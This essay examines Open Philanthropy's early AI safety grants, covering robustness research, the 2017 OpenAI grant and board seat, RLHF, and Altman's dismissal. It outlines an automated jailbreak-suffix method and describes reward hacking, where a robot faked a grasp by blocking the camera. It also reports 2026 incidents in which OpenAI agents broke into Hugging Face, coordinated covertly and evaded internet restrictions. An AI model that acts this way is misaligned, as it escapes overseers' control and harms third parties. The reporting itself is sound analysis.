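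Kolter, his student Andy Zou and four colleagues showed in 2023 that attackers could do this automatically. Their program adds a string of words and symbols to a request that the model would normally refuse. It works out which replacements in the string would make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing, tries some of them, keeps the best and repeats the process many times. The principle is the same as in the stop-sign example, except that the attacker changes words instead of pixels. The resulting strings looked like nonsense. Those that the team found using freely available models also worked on commercial models. They made GPT-3.5 comply with more than 80% of harmful requests, though Anthropic's Claude 2 complied with only about 2%.

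Robustness research had prepared people to find this problem but gave them no ready solution. Madry's defence assumes the attacker can make only tiny changes, which is a natural limit for pictures. Someone who wants to misuse a language model can write anything, so there is no obvious limit ε to train against.

The general idea of training on attacks has been more useful. In 2025 Anthropic tested separate programs that check users' questions and a model's answers for dangerous content. It had trained these programs on many generated examples, including disguised requests. In its automated tests, they reduced the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Perez, the former fellow, helped lead this work. Wagner has also worked on training language models to ignore malicious instructions hidden in web pages and documents.

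Researchers in this area also held defences to a demanding standard of proof. Many published defences had looked strong only because their inventors tested them with attacks that did not take the defence into account. In 2020 Tramèr, Madry and two colleagues broke 13 such defences for image classifiers. In October 2025 Tramèr and another team broke 12 defences for language models. Most of these had let almost no attacks through in their original tests, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. These findings were useful because a company that knows its defence is weak can at least add others, but they also show that much work remains.

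Madry and Kolter both took important safety posts at OpenAI. Madry became the first head of its Preparedness team, which assesses whether new models could cause catastrophes. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to work on reasoning, but said he would still contribute to safety. Kolter joined OpenAI's board a month later and became chair of the committee that reviews the safety of new models and can delay their release. He also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. Both men were leading experts on robustness before Open Philanthropy funded them, so OpenAI would probably have wanted them even without the grants.

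## The 2017 grant to OpenAI and its board seat

Open Philanthropy became involved with OpenAI years before Madry and Kolter did. In March 2017 it recommended a $30 million grant to the laboratory, paid at $10 million a year for three years, and Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky joined the board. He and one other director would jointly oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

### What Open Philanthropy wanted

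OpenAI first asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. In response, Open Philanthropy proposed this general support grant, which OpenAI could also spend on its main work at the time, making AI more capable. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership".

Based on its advisors' views, Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two leading groups trying to build transformative AI. It expected that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably influence the outcome far more than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy could not predict which problems would matter by then, so it preferred having a position inside OpenAI to supporting any particular line of research. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future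 policy problems and high-quality basic research.

When OpenAI began, it stressed the importance of distributing AI widely, whereas Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might have to stay secret. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement with OpenAI, though it thought new ones might arise.

People at the two organisations also had close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions, and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it announced the grant. The friendships probably made the partnership easier to arrange, but they also weakened the evidence for it, because two of the advisors Open Philanthropy relied on worked for the recipient. They may also have made the board seat less valuable, because Open Philanthropy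 already had friends inside OpenAI who cared about safety.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the $30 million grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that the money meant little to OpenAI and that it mainly gained an endorsement from a funder known for worrying about AI. He seems to have been wrong about the money. Elon Musk, the main early donor, gave $38 million in OpenAI's first years, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, so $30 million was a large sum for the nonprofit. Hoffman's point about the endorsement is stronger, since Open Philanthropy itself hoped that the partnership would make safety work more respectable, and it could have made OpenAI more respectable too.

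### Learning from human preferences

OpenAI's most influential safety research of the grant years appeared in June 2017. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Amodei and four colleagues, three of them at DeepMind, looked for a way to train a program when nobody can write down exactly what it should do. For example, it is hard to write a formula that rewards a simulated robot for a good backflip, but people can recognize one.

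The robot starts by moving more or less at random. A person watches two clips of it, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A neural network called a *reward model* learns from these choices to score the robot's behaviour at each moment, so that the clips the person prefers get higher totals. The robot then practises to earn high scores. As it improves, the person compares new clips, and the reward model learns from those too.

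If the reward model gives two clips totals of A and B, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

e^A / (e^A + e^B),

where e is about 2.718. Suppose the totals are 2 and 1. The model then expects the person to choose the first clip about 73% of the time. If the person chooses the second, training raises the second clip's score and lowers the first's. If the person chooses the first, training pushes the scores further apart, but only about a third as hard, because the model already expected that answer.

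The robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. On eight standard robot tasks, programs trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as programs trained on the true score. The results in seven Atari games were more mixed. In Qbert, the program never got past the first level, perhaps because people found short clips of that game confusing.

The experiments also showed that a person could end up rewarding behavior that only looked successful. One simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be holding it. AssistanceZero, a paper from Berkeley researchers, raised the same concern about language models eight years later.

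OpenAI soon applied the method to text. In 2020 its researchers trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, and people preferred its summaries to those of a model about ten times larger that had only learned to imitate summaries written by humans. OpenAI used a similar process for ChatGPT in 2022. The method made language models better at following instructions and much more useful, so it also bears on whether these grants hastened powerful AI.

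In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems debate a question, and a person decides who won. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than the truth against an equally able opponent. In a small test, the judge was a simple program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59% of the time. When two debaters chose the pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, it was right 89% of the time. The result was encouraging, but most real disputes are much harder to judge.

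Open Philanthropy deserves little credit for the 2017 paper. It came out only three months after the grant, DeepMind did part of the work, and Christiano and Amodei had already joined OpenAI. The grant may have done more for the later research, since it helped fund OpenAI as a whole. But OpenAI had asked for money for safety research, so its staff wanted to do some of this work before Karnofsky joined the board.

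### Open Philanthropy's own test

Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a deeper one after three years, when it would decide whether to renew the grant. Its three main questions were whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did or what Open Philanthropy thought, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading AI groups, and whether OpenAI's leaders still agreed with Open Philanthropy about the risks.

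Open Philanthropy does not appear to have renewed the grant, and by November 2025 it had not added a review to the grant's page. It may have reviewed the grant privately or published a review elsewhere, but outsiders have to answer the questions from other evidence.

OpenAI remained a leader. It released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022, and by 2026 investors valued it at $852 billion. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for seeing OpenAI's importance when most people had never heard of it.

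There is much less evidence that the partnership changed OpenAI's behaviour. During Karnofsky's time on the board, OpenAI enlarged its safety and policy teams and at first withheld the full version of GPT-2. In 2018 it published a charter promising to stop competing with any safety-conscious rival that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help that rival instead. These steps fit what Karnofsky had planned to argue for. But Amodei, Christiano and some of OpenAI's founders had similar concerns, and directors usually keep board discussions confidential, so outsiders cannot easily separate his influence from theirs.

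On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karnofsky disagreed that the grant had done more harm than good. He thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and cared more about the risks than whatever company would otherwise have taken its place. He also said the board seat had let Open Philanthropy help with governance at "a crucial early time". This is a reasonable defence, but he gave no example of a decision the board would have made differently without him.

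There was mostly no agreement, judging by what the people closest to Karnofsky did. Amodei left OpenAI to build a competitor, where Karnofsky later went to work. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had moved from DeepMind to lead OpenAI's alignment research, resigned and said publicly that safety had become a lower priority than products.

### Who held the seat?

Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI (2018) announced that the remaining directors were Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Sam Altman and Karnofsky. The other three had all co-founded the laboratory, so Karnofsky was the only outsider, with a quarter of the votes. His share soon fell as the board grew. The counts below mostly follow Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which draws on tax filings and archived web pages.

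| Date | Directors | Director linked to Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | 6 | Karnofsky |
| February 2018 | 4 | Karnofsky |
| December 2020 | 8 | Karnofsky |
| Early November 2023 | 6 | Helen Toner, a former employee |
| Late November 2023 | 3 | None |

In the same 2018 announcement, OpenAI said it would need to spend much more on staff and computing power. Its founders had already discussed turning it into a business and disagreed about who would be in charge. Emails shown at a later trial indicate that Brockman and Sutskever did not want Musk or anyone else to have control, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who reported from the courtroom.

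In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The new structure was probably the most important change at OpenAI while Karnofsky was a director. His part in it is not public. The nonprofit kept formal control, but OpenAI now had investors and employees who would lose money if the board put the mission ahead of the business.

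Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, now one of its main competitors, with Daniela and several colleagues. Willison's *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding* quotes a New York Times report that the departing researchers had first asked the board, without success, to push Altman out. Karnofsky was a director at the time. If he took part in the decision, his ties to the Amodeis gave him a serious conflict of interest. If he stood aside, Open Philanthropy's seat was of no use in OpenAI's worst dispute up to that point.

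Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Loeber attributes this to a potential conflict of interest, since Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. Helen Toner joined the board that September. OpenAI (2021) noted that she had once advised policymakers and grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, but did not mention Karnofsky or the grant. She worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy also funded.

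Loeber inferred from these connections that Karnofsky had chosen Toner to take over his seat. A reader commented on the essay that the agreement about the seat had lasted only three years, so Karnofsky could have nominated her but could not have forced the board to accept her. The reader's account is more convincing, because the grant's term had ended by then and OpenAI's directors could choose new members. Toner may well have got her seat partly through people she met through Open Philanthropy, but nothing suggests that she represented it on the board.

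### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Three directors resigned in the first seven months of 2023, and the others could not agree on replacements. The six who remained were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. On 17 November, Sutskever, Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. Altman and Brockman were unlikely to vote for this, so a majority required all four of the others. Loeber thought the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three who resigned had stayed.

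Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, described the preparations under oath in October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he wrote a 52-page memo for the other three in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever admitted he had not checked some of her claims with the people they concerned.

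Other witnesses supported parts of the complaint. Toner testified that the board learned about ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

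Soon after the board fired Altman, Toner said the reason was a lack of trust, not AI safety (Fortune, 2023). Many people had assumed that directors worried about AI risk had fired him for moving too fast. Trust and safety are connected, though, because a board cannot oversee safety if it cannot rely on what the chief executive tells it.

In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported removing her. OpenAI's lawyers later asked him about this, and also about Karnofsky's marriage and Toner's earlier work at Open Philanthropy. He knew only vaguely about that work, and his answers provided no evidence that Open Philanthropy or Anthropic had any part in the dismissal.

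More than 95% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman and Brockman returned, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, and Microsoft offered to employ the two men in a new research division. When executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner answered that this could be consistent with the company's mission. Sutskever disagreed and supported Altman's return. Within five days Altman was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

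### Why the board lost

On paper, OpenAI's directors were very powerful. A nonprofit has no shareholders who can overrule its board. They chose their own successors, controlled the company through the nonprofit, and could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. They had a legal duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. That duty also limited what Open Philanthropy could expect from its grant, because no director could properly vote as a donor instructed.

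But the board had no legal power to make employees stay or Microsoft keep providing money and computers. Many employees owned a share of future profits and were about to sell some of it at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and could hire the people who understood it. The directors could therefore enforce their decision only if they were willing to let the company collapse, and at least one of the four was not.

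They also made mistakes. They gave the staff and the public hardly any explanation, even though they were asking people to accept a sudden change that might cost them a lot of money. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, testified that the board had not followed a process people could trust, according to Robertson and colleagues. Better preparation might have saved the decision. Toner and McCauley argued more broadly in *The Economist* the following May that self-governance of the kind OpenAI had tried "will not suffice", even with every advantage (quoted in Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*).

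Open Philanthropy does not seem to have taken part in any of this, so it would be wrong to blame the grant directly for the failed dismissal. But the crisis exposes a weakness in the original plan. Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to OpenAI when powerful AI approached, and it thought that might take 20 years, but it arranged only a three-year partnership. Karnofsky stayed longer, but still left more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. A longer agreement might have helped, though Karnofsky's engagement to Amodei's sister was already a risk to his independence in 2017, and no agreement could have protected the seat from investors as large as Microsoft.

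### OpenAI's new structure

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit board's control of the business. According to *OpenAI* (2025), an 80,000 Hours interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, the attorneys general of California and Delaware prevented this and made the company accept 20 requirements. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received about 26% of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion.

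Musk had sued to undo the change. He accused Altman of stealing a charity (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*) and sought tens of billions of dollars in damages and the removal of Altman and Brockman from their posts (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). In May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. By then, both big early donors had lost their influence over the laboratory, Musk after a quarrel and Open Philanthropy much more quietly.

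The foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs, now oversees safety across OpenAI. Christiano joined the foundation's board and this committee in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the company's board as well, but the OpenAI Foundation described him as a non-voting observer there. Christiano has a long history with both OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, and Kolter once received an Open Philanthropy grant, so people from the funder's old network are again involved in OpenAI's safety decisions. The grant deserves little credit for that, because Christiano's experience is reason enough to appoint him. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on AI safety for the US government.

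He joined during a difficult year for OpenAI. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September another agent got around a restriction on internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI responded by pausing other training and testing that let its most capable models use tools.

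A few days later OpenAI shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI gave up time and probably revenue by taking these steps, which is what Open Philanthropy would have hoped for in 2017. But OpenAI paused training only after its agents had attacked another company, and it is unclear how far the foundation's committee, rather than the company's managers, made the decisions.

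## Whether the grants sped up the development of powerful AI

The most serious charge against the early safety donors is that they helped create the danger they feared. Critics say that people worried about AI introduced DeepMind to its first big investor, inspired Elon Musk and Sam Altman to start OpenAI, gave OpenAI money and credibility, and supplied the staff who later founded Anthropic. The evidence for these claims varies, but in each case it is easier to show that the donors played some part than that AI would have developed more slowly without them.

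### DeepMind's first investor

DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, which MIRI co-hosted and Thiel's donations helped fund. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) describes how Hassabis got Thiel interested by talking about chess. Thiel then made the first major investment in DeepMind.

The introduction to Thiel did not guarantee an investment in DeepMind. Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, gives much of the credit for the investment to Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm, Founders Fund. According to Shortform's (2026) summary of a podcast interview, Nosek championed DeepMind when most people considered AI a dead end, and Thiel encouraged his partners to make such unpopular bets.

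If few other investors were willing, losing Thiel could have delayed DeepMind by months or more. But Thiel already knew many people interested in AI and might have met Hassabis elsewhere. Other money followed fairly soon. Jaan Tallinn's fund invested in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014. There is good evidence that the Summit helped DeepMind get started but only weak evidence that it changed the pace of AI. Open Philanthropy had no part in it.

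### Musk, Altman and the founding of OpenAI

Hoffman wrote in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) that the arguments of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom had convinced Musk that AI was dangerous. He also retold a conversation at Musk's rocket factory, in which Musk said people would need a colony on Mars in case AI turned against them, and Hassabis answered that the AI would follow them there. This was in about 2012, two years before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, so the book probably strengthened a worry Musk already had.

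Musk attended the Puerto Rico meeting in January 2015 and had co-founded OpenAI by the end of the year. Altman recommended *Superintelligence* on his blog that February. In a May email that later became evidence in Musk's lawsuit, he told Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Altman agreed with Yudkowsky and Bostrom that powerful AI would matter enormously, but they had not recommended the course he drew from it.

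In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a critic, and he knew about DeepMind's funding only from others, but he knew firsthand how OpenAI was started.

The evidence that these ideas influenced OpenAI's founders is therefore strong. It is less clear how much of that influence was due to donors, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom had both begun writing about AI before they had much funding.

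The effect of OpenAI's founding on the pace of AI is harder to judge. Several commenters on Hoffman's essay thought he was wrong to describe a race between only two laboratories. Google Brain and the AI groups at Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were all older than OpenAI. One commenter argued that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, had done far more to start a race by alarming governments and scientists in Asia.

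These were sensible objections in 2017, but they have become weaker. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao reported that other companies had the researchers and the money to build very large language models but chose not to commit to them. Google had invented the transformer, the type of neural network these models use, but its leaders rejected a proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model, and agreed only after ChatGPT alarmed them. Some critics conclude that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. That is a guess, and Google might have changed its mind for another reason, but without OpenAI such a product would probably have arrived at least a year later.

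### What $30 million was worth to OpenAI

OpenAI has put the total donations to its nonprofit at about $130.5 million, much less than the $1 billion in pledges its founders announced in 2015. Open Philanthropy's grant was therefore a larger share of the nonprofit's funding than it would have been if the pledges had been paid in full.

| Source of money | Amount | Open Philanthropy's $30m as a percentage |
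|---|---|---|
| Pledges announced in 2015 | $1bn | 3% |
| Donations actually received | About $130.5m | 23% |
| Musk's donations, part of that total | $38m | 79% |
| Microsoft's investment in 2019 | $1bn | 3% |

Altman originally asked Musk for $30 million over five years, according to evidence described in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI the same amount over three years, which turned out to be nearly a quarter of OpenAI's income. Open Philanthropy had written in *OpenAI general support* (2017) that it was comfortable with its share because OpenAI had significant money from elsewhere.

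Law360 reported that by 2017 OpenAI's founders were arguing about how to raise billions. The grant was too small to meet that need, but it could help pay the staff until someone else did, which mattered more when Musk withheld money during the argument. OpenAI says that Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, stepped in to cover salaries and operations. So OpenAI was short of cash soon after the grant, but it also had a rich supporter ready to help.

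Defenders of the grant think OpenAI would have gone ahead without it, either by asking its first donors for more money or by creating its for-profit company sooner. They say Altman invited Open Philanthropy to take part and would not have minded a refusal. Start-ups often give early backers a board seat, so offering one does not show that OpenAI was desperate.

The best reply is that research depends partly on luck, and money buys more attempts. Suppose that each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract a company such as Microsoft. With $100 million, OpenAI's chance of at least one success would be

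1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

With $130 million, it would be

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ = 73%.

With these invented numbers, the grant raises OpenAI's chance of success by about ten percentage points. The true effect was probably smaller, since other donors would have replaced some of the money and OpenAI could have saved its funds for the most promising experiments. Still, the example shows how a grant can matter even when the laboratory would have stayed open without it.

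### Did the grant buy an endorsement?

The critic Benjamin Hoffman argued in 2017 that the grant was harmful whether or not OpenAI needed the money. If $30 million was a lot to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy had enlarged an organisation that Hoffman believed was increasing the risk from AI. If it was a little, Open Philanthropy had mainly given OpenAI an endorsement in return for the board seat, which Hoffman therefore called expensive despite its low price in dollars.

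Commenters offered more innocent explanations. OpenAI might have valued Karnofsky's advice and asked for a donation so that it could refuse seats to other groups, or the two sides might have wanted a three-year trial before a larger commitment. One commenter saw no evidence that OpenAI needed an endorsement, since it had famous founders and could hire whomever it liked. Hoffman replied that he worried about people who would become interested in AI safety a year later, see Open Philanthropy funding both MIRI and OpenAI, hear little criticism of either, and assume that the experts approved.

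This is plausible, and the grant may also have discouraged effective altruists from criticising OpenAI in public. But no one, including Hoffman, has shown how many people joined OpenAI or held back criticism because of the grant. OpenAI had already hired respected safety researchers such as Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and their presence was also an endorsement.

In his longer essay, Hoffman considered two possibilities. If DeepMind and OpenAI were doing research that could lead to superintelligence, a second strong laboratory would make DeepMind less willing to slow down and check its work, and OpenAI's habit of publishing its results would help competitors who cared less about safety. If their research was not leading there, OpenAI would merely draw money, talent and Karnofsky's time away from groups such as MIRI and FHI. Hoffman wrongly thought the second possibility was more likely.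 The laboratories' methods have proved far more powerful than he expected, and safety groups have more money now than they did then. His warning about a race was therefore more important than he thought.

Karnofsky answered the general charge on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He agreed that faster progress was bad, all else being equal, because it left less time to prepare. He also wanted people to judge the grant separately from OpenAI, because of the board seat.

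One of his defences, described in the previous section, was that a less careful company would probably have taken OpenAI's place. This defence works only if that company would have appeared at about the same time. If none would have appeared for years, as Hao's reporting suggests, OpenAI greatly sped up AI development, even though it was more concerned about safety than that company would have been. The board seat is a stronger defence, but only if Karnofsky achieved something with it.

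Karnofsky said in the same interview that a funder should not act on a theory that a bit more homework could have shown to be wrong. The 2017 grant page falls short of this standard in one respect, because it explains how the partnership might reduce risk but doesn't mention that the money or the endorsement might speed up AI. Hoffman raised both problems within weeks. Open Philanthropy may have discussed them privately, but it should have included them in a public explanation of its largest AI grant.

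### Days or months?

A rough estimate of the expected acceleration is the chance that the grant made a decisive difference, multiplied by the number of months that powerful AI would, in that case, have been delayed without it. The money and the endorsement could each have had an effect, so the table lists them separately. All the figures are illustrative.

| Route | Assumptions | Chance that the grant was decisive | Delay without it | Expected acceleration |
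|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Low | 1% | 3 months | 0.03 months, or about a day |
| Money | High | 20% | 12 months | 2.4 months |
| Endorsement | Low | 1% | 6 months | 0.06 months, or about two days |
| Endorsement | High | 10% | 36 months | 3.6 months |

For the money, the high estimate of the chance is twice the result of the example with 1% experiments. The high estimate of the delay is 12 months because OpenAI spent around $30 million in 2017, so the grant was worth roughly a year of its work at that time. A reader who thinks OpenAI might have collapsed could use a smaller chance of a longer delay. A 5% chance of a three-year delay gives an expected delay of 1.8 months, which is within the same range.

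The endorsement would have mattered mainly by bringing people to OpenAI. One defender of the grant guessed that staff who shared Open Philanthropy's concerns had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years, but did not think most of them were there because of the grant. The table uses that range for the delay and a 1% or 10% chance that these staff would have stayed away without the grant. This is unrealistic because it treats them as making a single decision, when some might have stayed away while others came.

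The low assumptions about the money seem closer to the truth. Someone replaced Musk's donations when he withheld them, and Microsoft's investment was 33 times as large as the grant. A 5% chance of a four-month delay would give an expected delay of 0.2 months, or about six days. The effect of the endorsement is harder to judge. It could have been larger than the effect of the money, as Hoffman suspected, but there are no good data on why people joined.

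Even the high estimates of the speedup are far below the several years that some critics attribute to OpenAI as a whole. Open Philanthropy deserves neither the blame for everything OpenAI did after 2017 nor the credit for all of its safety research.

### GPT-3 and the founding of Anthropic

The best evidence that people worried about AI sped it up comes from inside OpenAI. Amodei wanted to extend learning from human preferences beyond simulated robots, and needed a language model good enough to discuss people's values with them. According to Hao, this is partly why he began working with Alec Radford, who had built the first GPT model. They and their colleagues trained GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters.

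In April 2019 OpenAI's researchers showed an enlarged version to Bill Gates, who had been the main doubter at Microsoft. Hao reports that the demonstration persuaded him just enough for the investment to go through. So safety researchers had helped build the system that secured $1 billion for OpenAI.

Amodei then argued for making GPT-3 as large as possible. Some colleagues wanted to go more gradually, but he thought OpenAI should get ahead quickly and delay the release to allow time to make the model safe. OpenAI planned to use all 10,000 chips in a new supercomputer from Microsoft, at a time when people considered a few dozen chips a lot. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as any earlier language model of the same general type.

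In January 2020 Amodei and three other future founders of Anthropic, with several colleagues, published a paper on *scaling laws*. These are formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more data, parameters or computing power. If L measures the model's error in predicting text and C is the computing power used to train it, the paper found that with a well-chosen model size

L is proportional to C^−0.05.

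Ten times as much computing power therefore multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. This reduction was steady over a very wide range of computing power, so companies could expect models to keep improving as they got larger. GPT-3 then gave them a working example. Hao reports that it led DeepMind to put more resources into language models, though Google's leaders waited until ChatGPT came out to do the same.

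There is strong evidence that safety-minded researchers accelerated AI, but much less evidence that grants caused them to do so. Amodei had worked at Google and joined OpenAI before Open Philanthropy's grant, and he could have found a job at any leading laboratory. Radford and Ilya Sutskever, who was also keen on larger models, did not come from the AI safety community. The grant helped fund OpenAI during this work, but the estimate above already includes that effect.

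Anthropic, which Amodei and his colleagues founded after they left, became another strong competitor. Its founders said they wanted to put safety first, but critics say it has given the other companies one more reason to hurry. Two of the field's main donors, Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, helped start it directly by investing in its first round, though these were private investments, not grants. Tallinn has called criticism of such investments fair, but says critics greatly overestimate how much his money sped up AI.

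The 2017 grant probably had little to do with Anthropic's founding. Several of the founders were already working together, and their dispute with OpenAI's leaders could have happened without Karnofsky on the board. The grant therefore contributed at most a little to whatever good or harm Anthropic has done.

### Did the benefits need these grants?

Defenders of the grants can point out that safety staff at OpenAI helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, that OpenAI and Anthropic both built safety teams, and that some founders of both companies took extreme risks seriously from the start. A commenter on Hoffman's essay thought researchers would listen more readily to a leading lab than to MIRI, which had often struggled to get their attention.

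Much of this would have happened without the grants, including the 2017 paper on human preferences, for the reasons given earlier. OpenAI's founders had formed their views before Open Philanthropy got involved. If OpenAI would have raised the money anyway, as the grant's defenders say, it would also have paid for most of the same safety work. Defenders who use that argument to excuse the grant for speeding up AI can't also credit it with that work.

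Human feedback also counts both for and against the grants, because it helped turn language models into products that millions of people would use, which brought in the money for larger models.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. One defender took this as proof that the 2017 grant had succeeded. But the amount was fixed, and a critic pointed out that the computing power used to train leading models was growing by a factor of about 4.2 a year. If OpenAI's total grew at this rate, it would be about 311 times (4.2⁴) as large after four years, and the promised amount would be less than 0.1% of it in 2027. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

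The board seat is the one benefit that clearly required the grant. According to second-hand reports, it led to improvements at OpenAI that confidentiality agreements prevent people from describing, but outsiders cannot check these reports. Supporters have sometimes used very favourable numbers instead. One imagined that the grant sped up the race by 0.001% and made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. Over ten years, 0.001% is less than an hour, far below even the low estimate in the table. A sceptic answered that a speed-up of 0.1%, or three to four days, might outweigh the extra attention to safety, but neither of them had any measurement of the 5%.

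Faster progress may also have had an unplanned benefit, because it probably led Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to change their minds about AI risk sooner. ChatGPT alarmed Bengio after years of argument had failed to, and Hinton began giving public warnings soon afterwards. If such a system had appeared later, people would have had more years before powerful AI arrived, but they might have spent fewer of them preparing for it.

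### Evidence that could change the estimate

Musk's lawsuit produced hundreds of pieces of evidence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but the verdict does not settle whether the grants sped up AI development. PBS's *Jury sides with OpenAI* reported that the jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. They therefore did not have to decide what his donations had achieved, let alone Open Philanthropy's.

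OpenAI's financial records from early 2017 would be more useful than the verdict for estimating the grant's effect. If another donor was ready to give $30 million that spring, the effect of the money was close to zero. If managers were planning to cut staff or cancel experiments, its effect was probably larger. Emails between Altman and Karnofsky might show whether Altman mainly wanted the money, the advice or the endorsement.

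Board minutes from 2018 to 2020 could show whether Karnofsky argued for slowing down the GPT models or changing the terms of Microsoft's investment, and whether anyone listened. To measure how much Open Philanthropy's endorsement helped OpenAI recruit, someone would have to ask the people OpenAI hired in those years why they joined and whether the endorsement influenced them.

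## Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington. The grant was nearly twice as large as the one to OpenAI. By 2021 several of CSET's researchers had moved to the White House, where they helped design the controls that limit China's access to advanced AI chips. No other early AI safety grant is as directly connected to a major government policy.

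### Why the money went to Jason Matheny

CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. He had also worked in global health and co-founded New Harvest, a nonprofit that promotes meat grown from animal cells. Open Philanthropy thought he combined government experience, concern about new technologies and an interest in cost-effective ways of doing good "to a unique degree". Its staff asked leaders in defence and intelligence about him and concluded that those leaders respected him.

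Matheny recruited people whom officials would take seriously, including a former CIA specialist on Chinese science, a former chief judge of the US military's appeals court, and Helen Toner, who later joined OpenAI's board.

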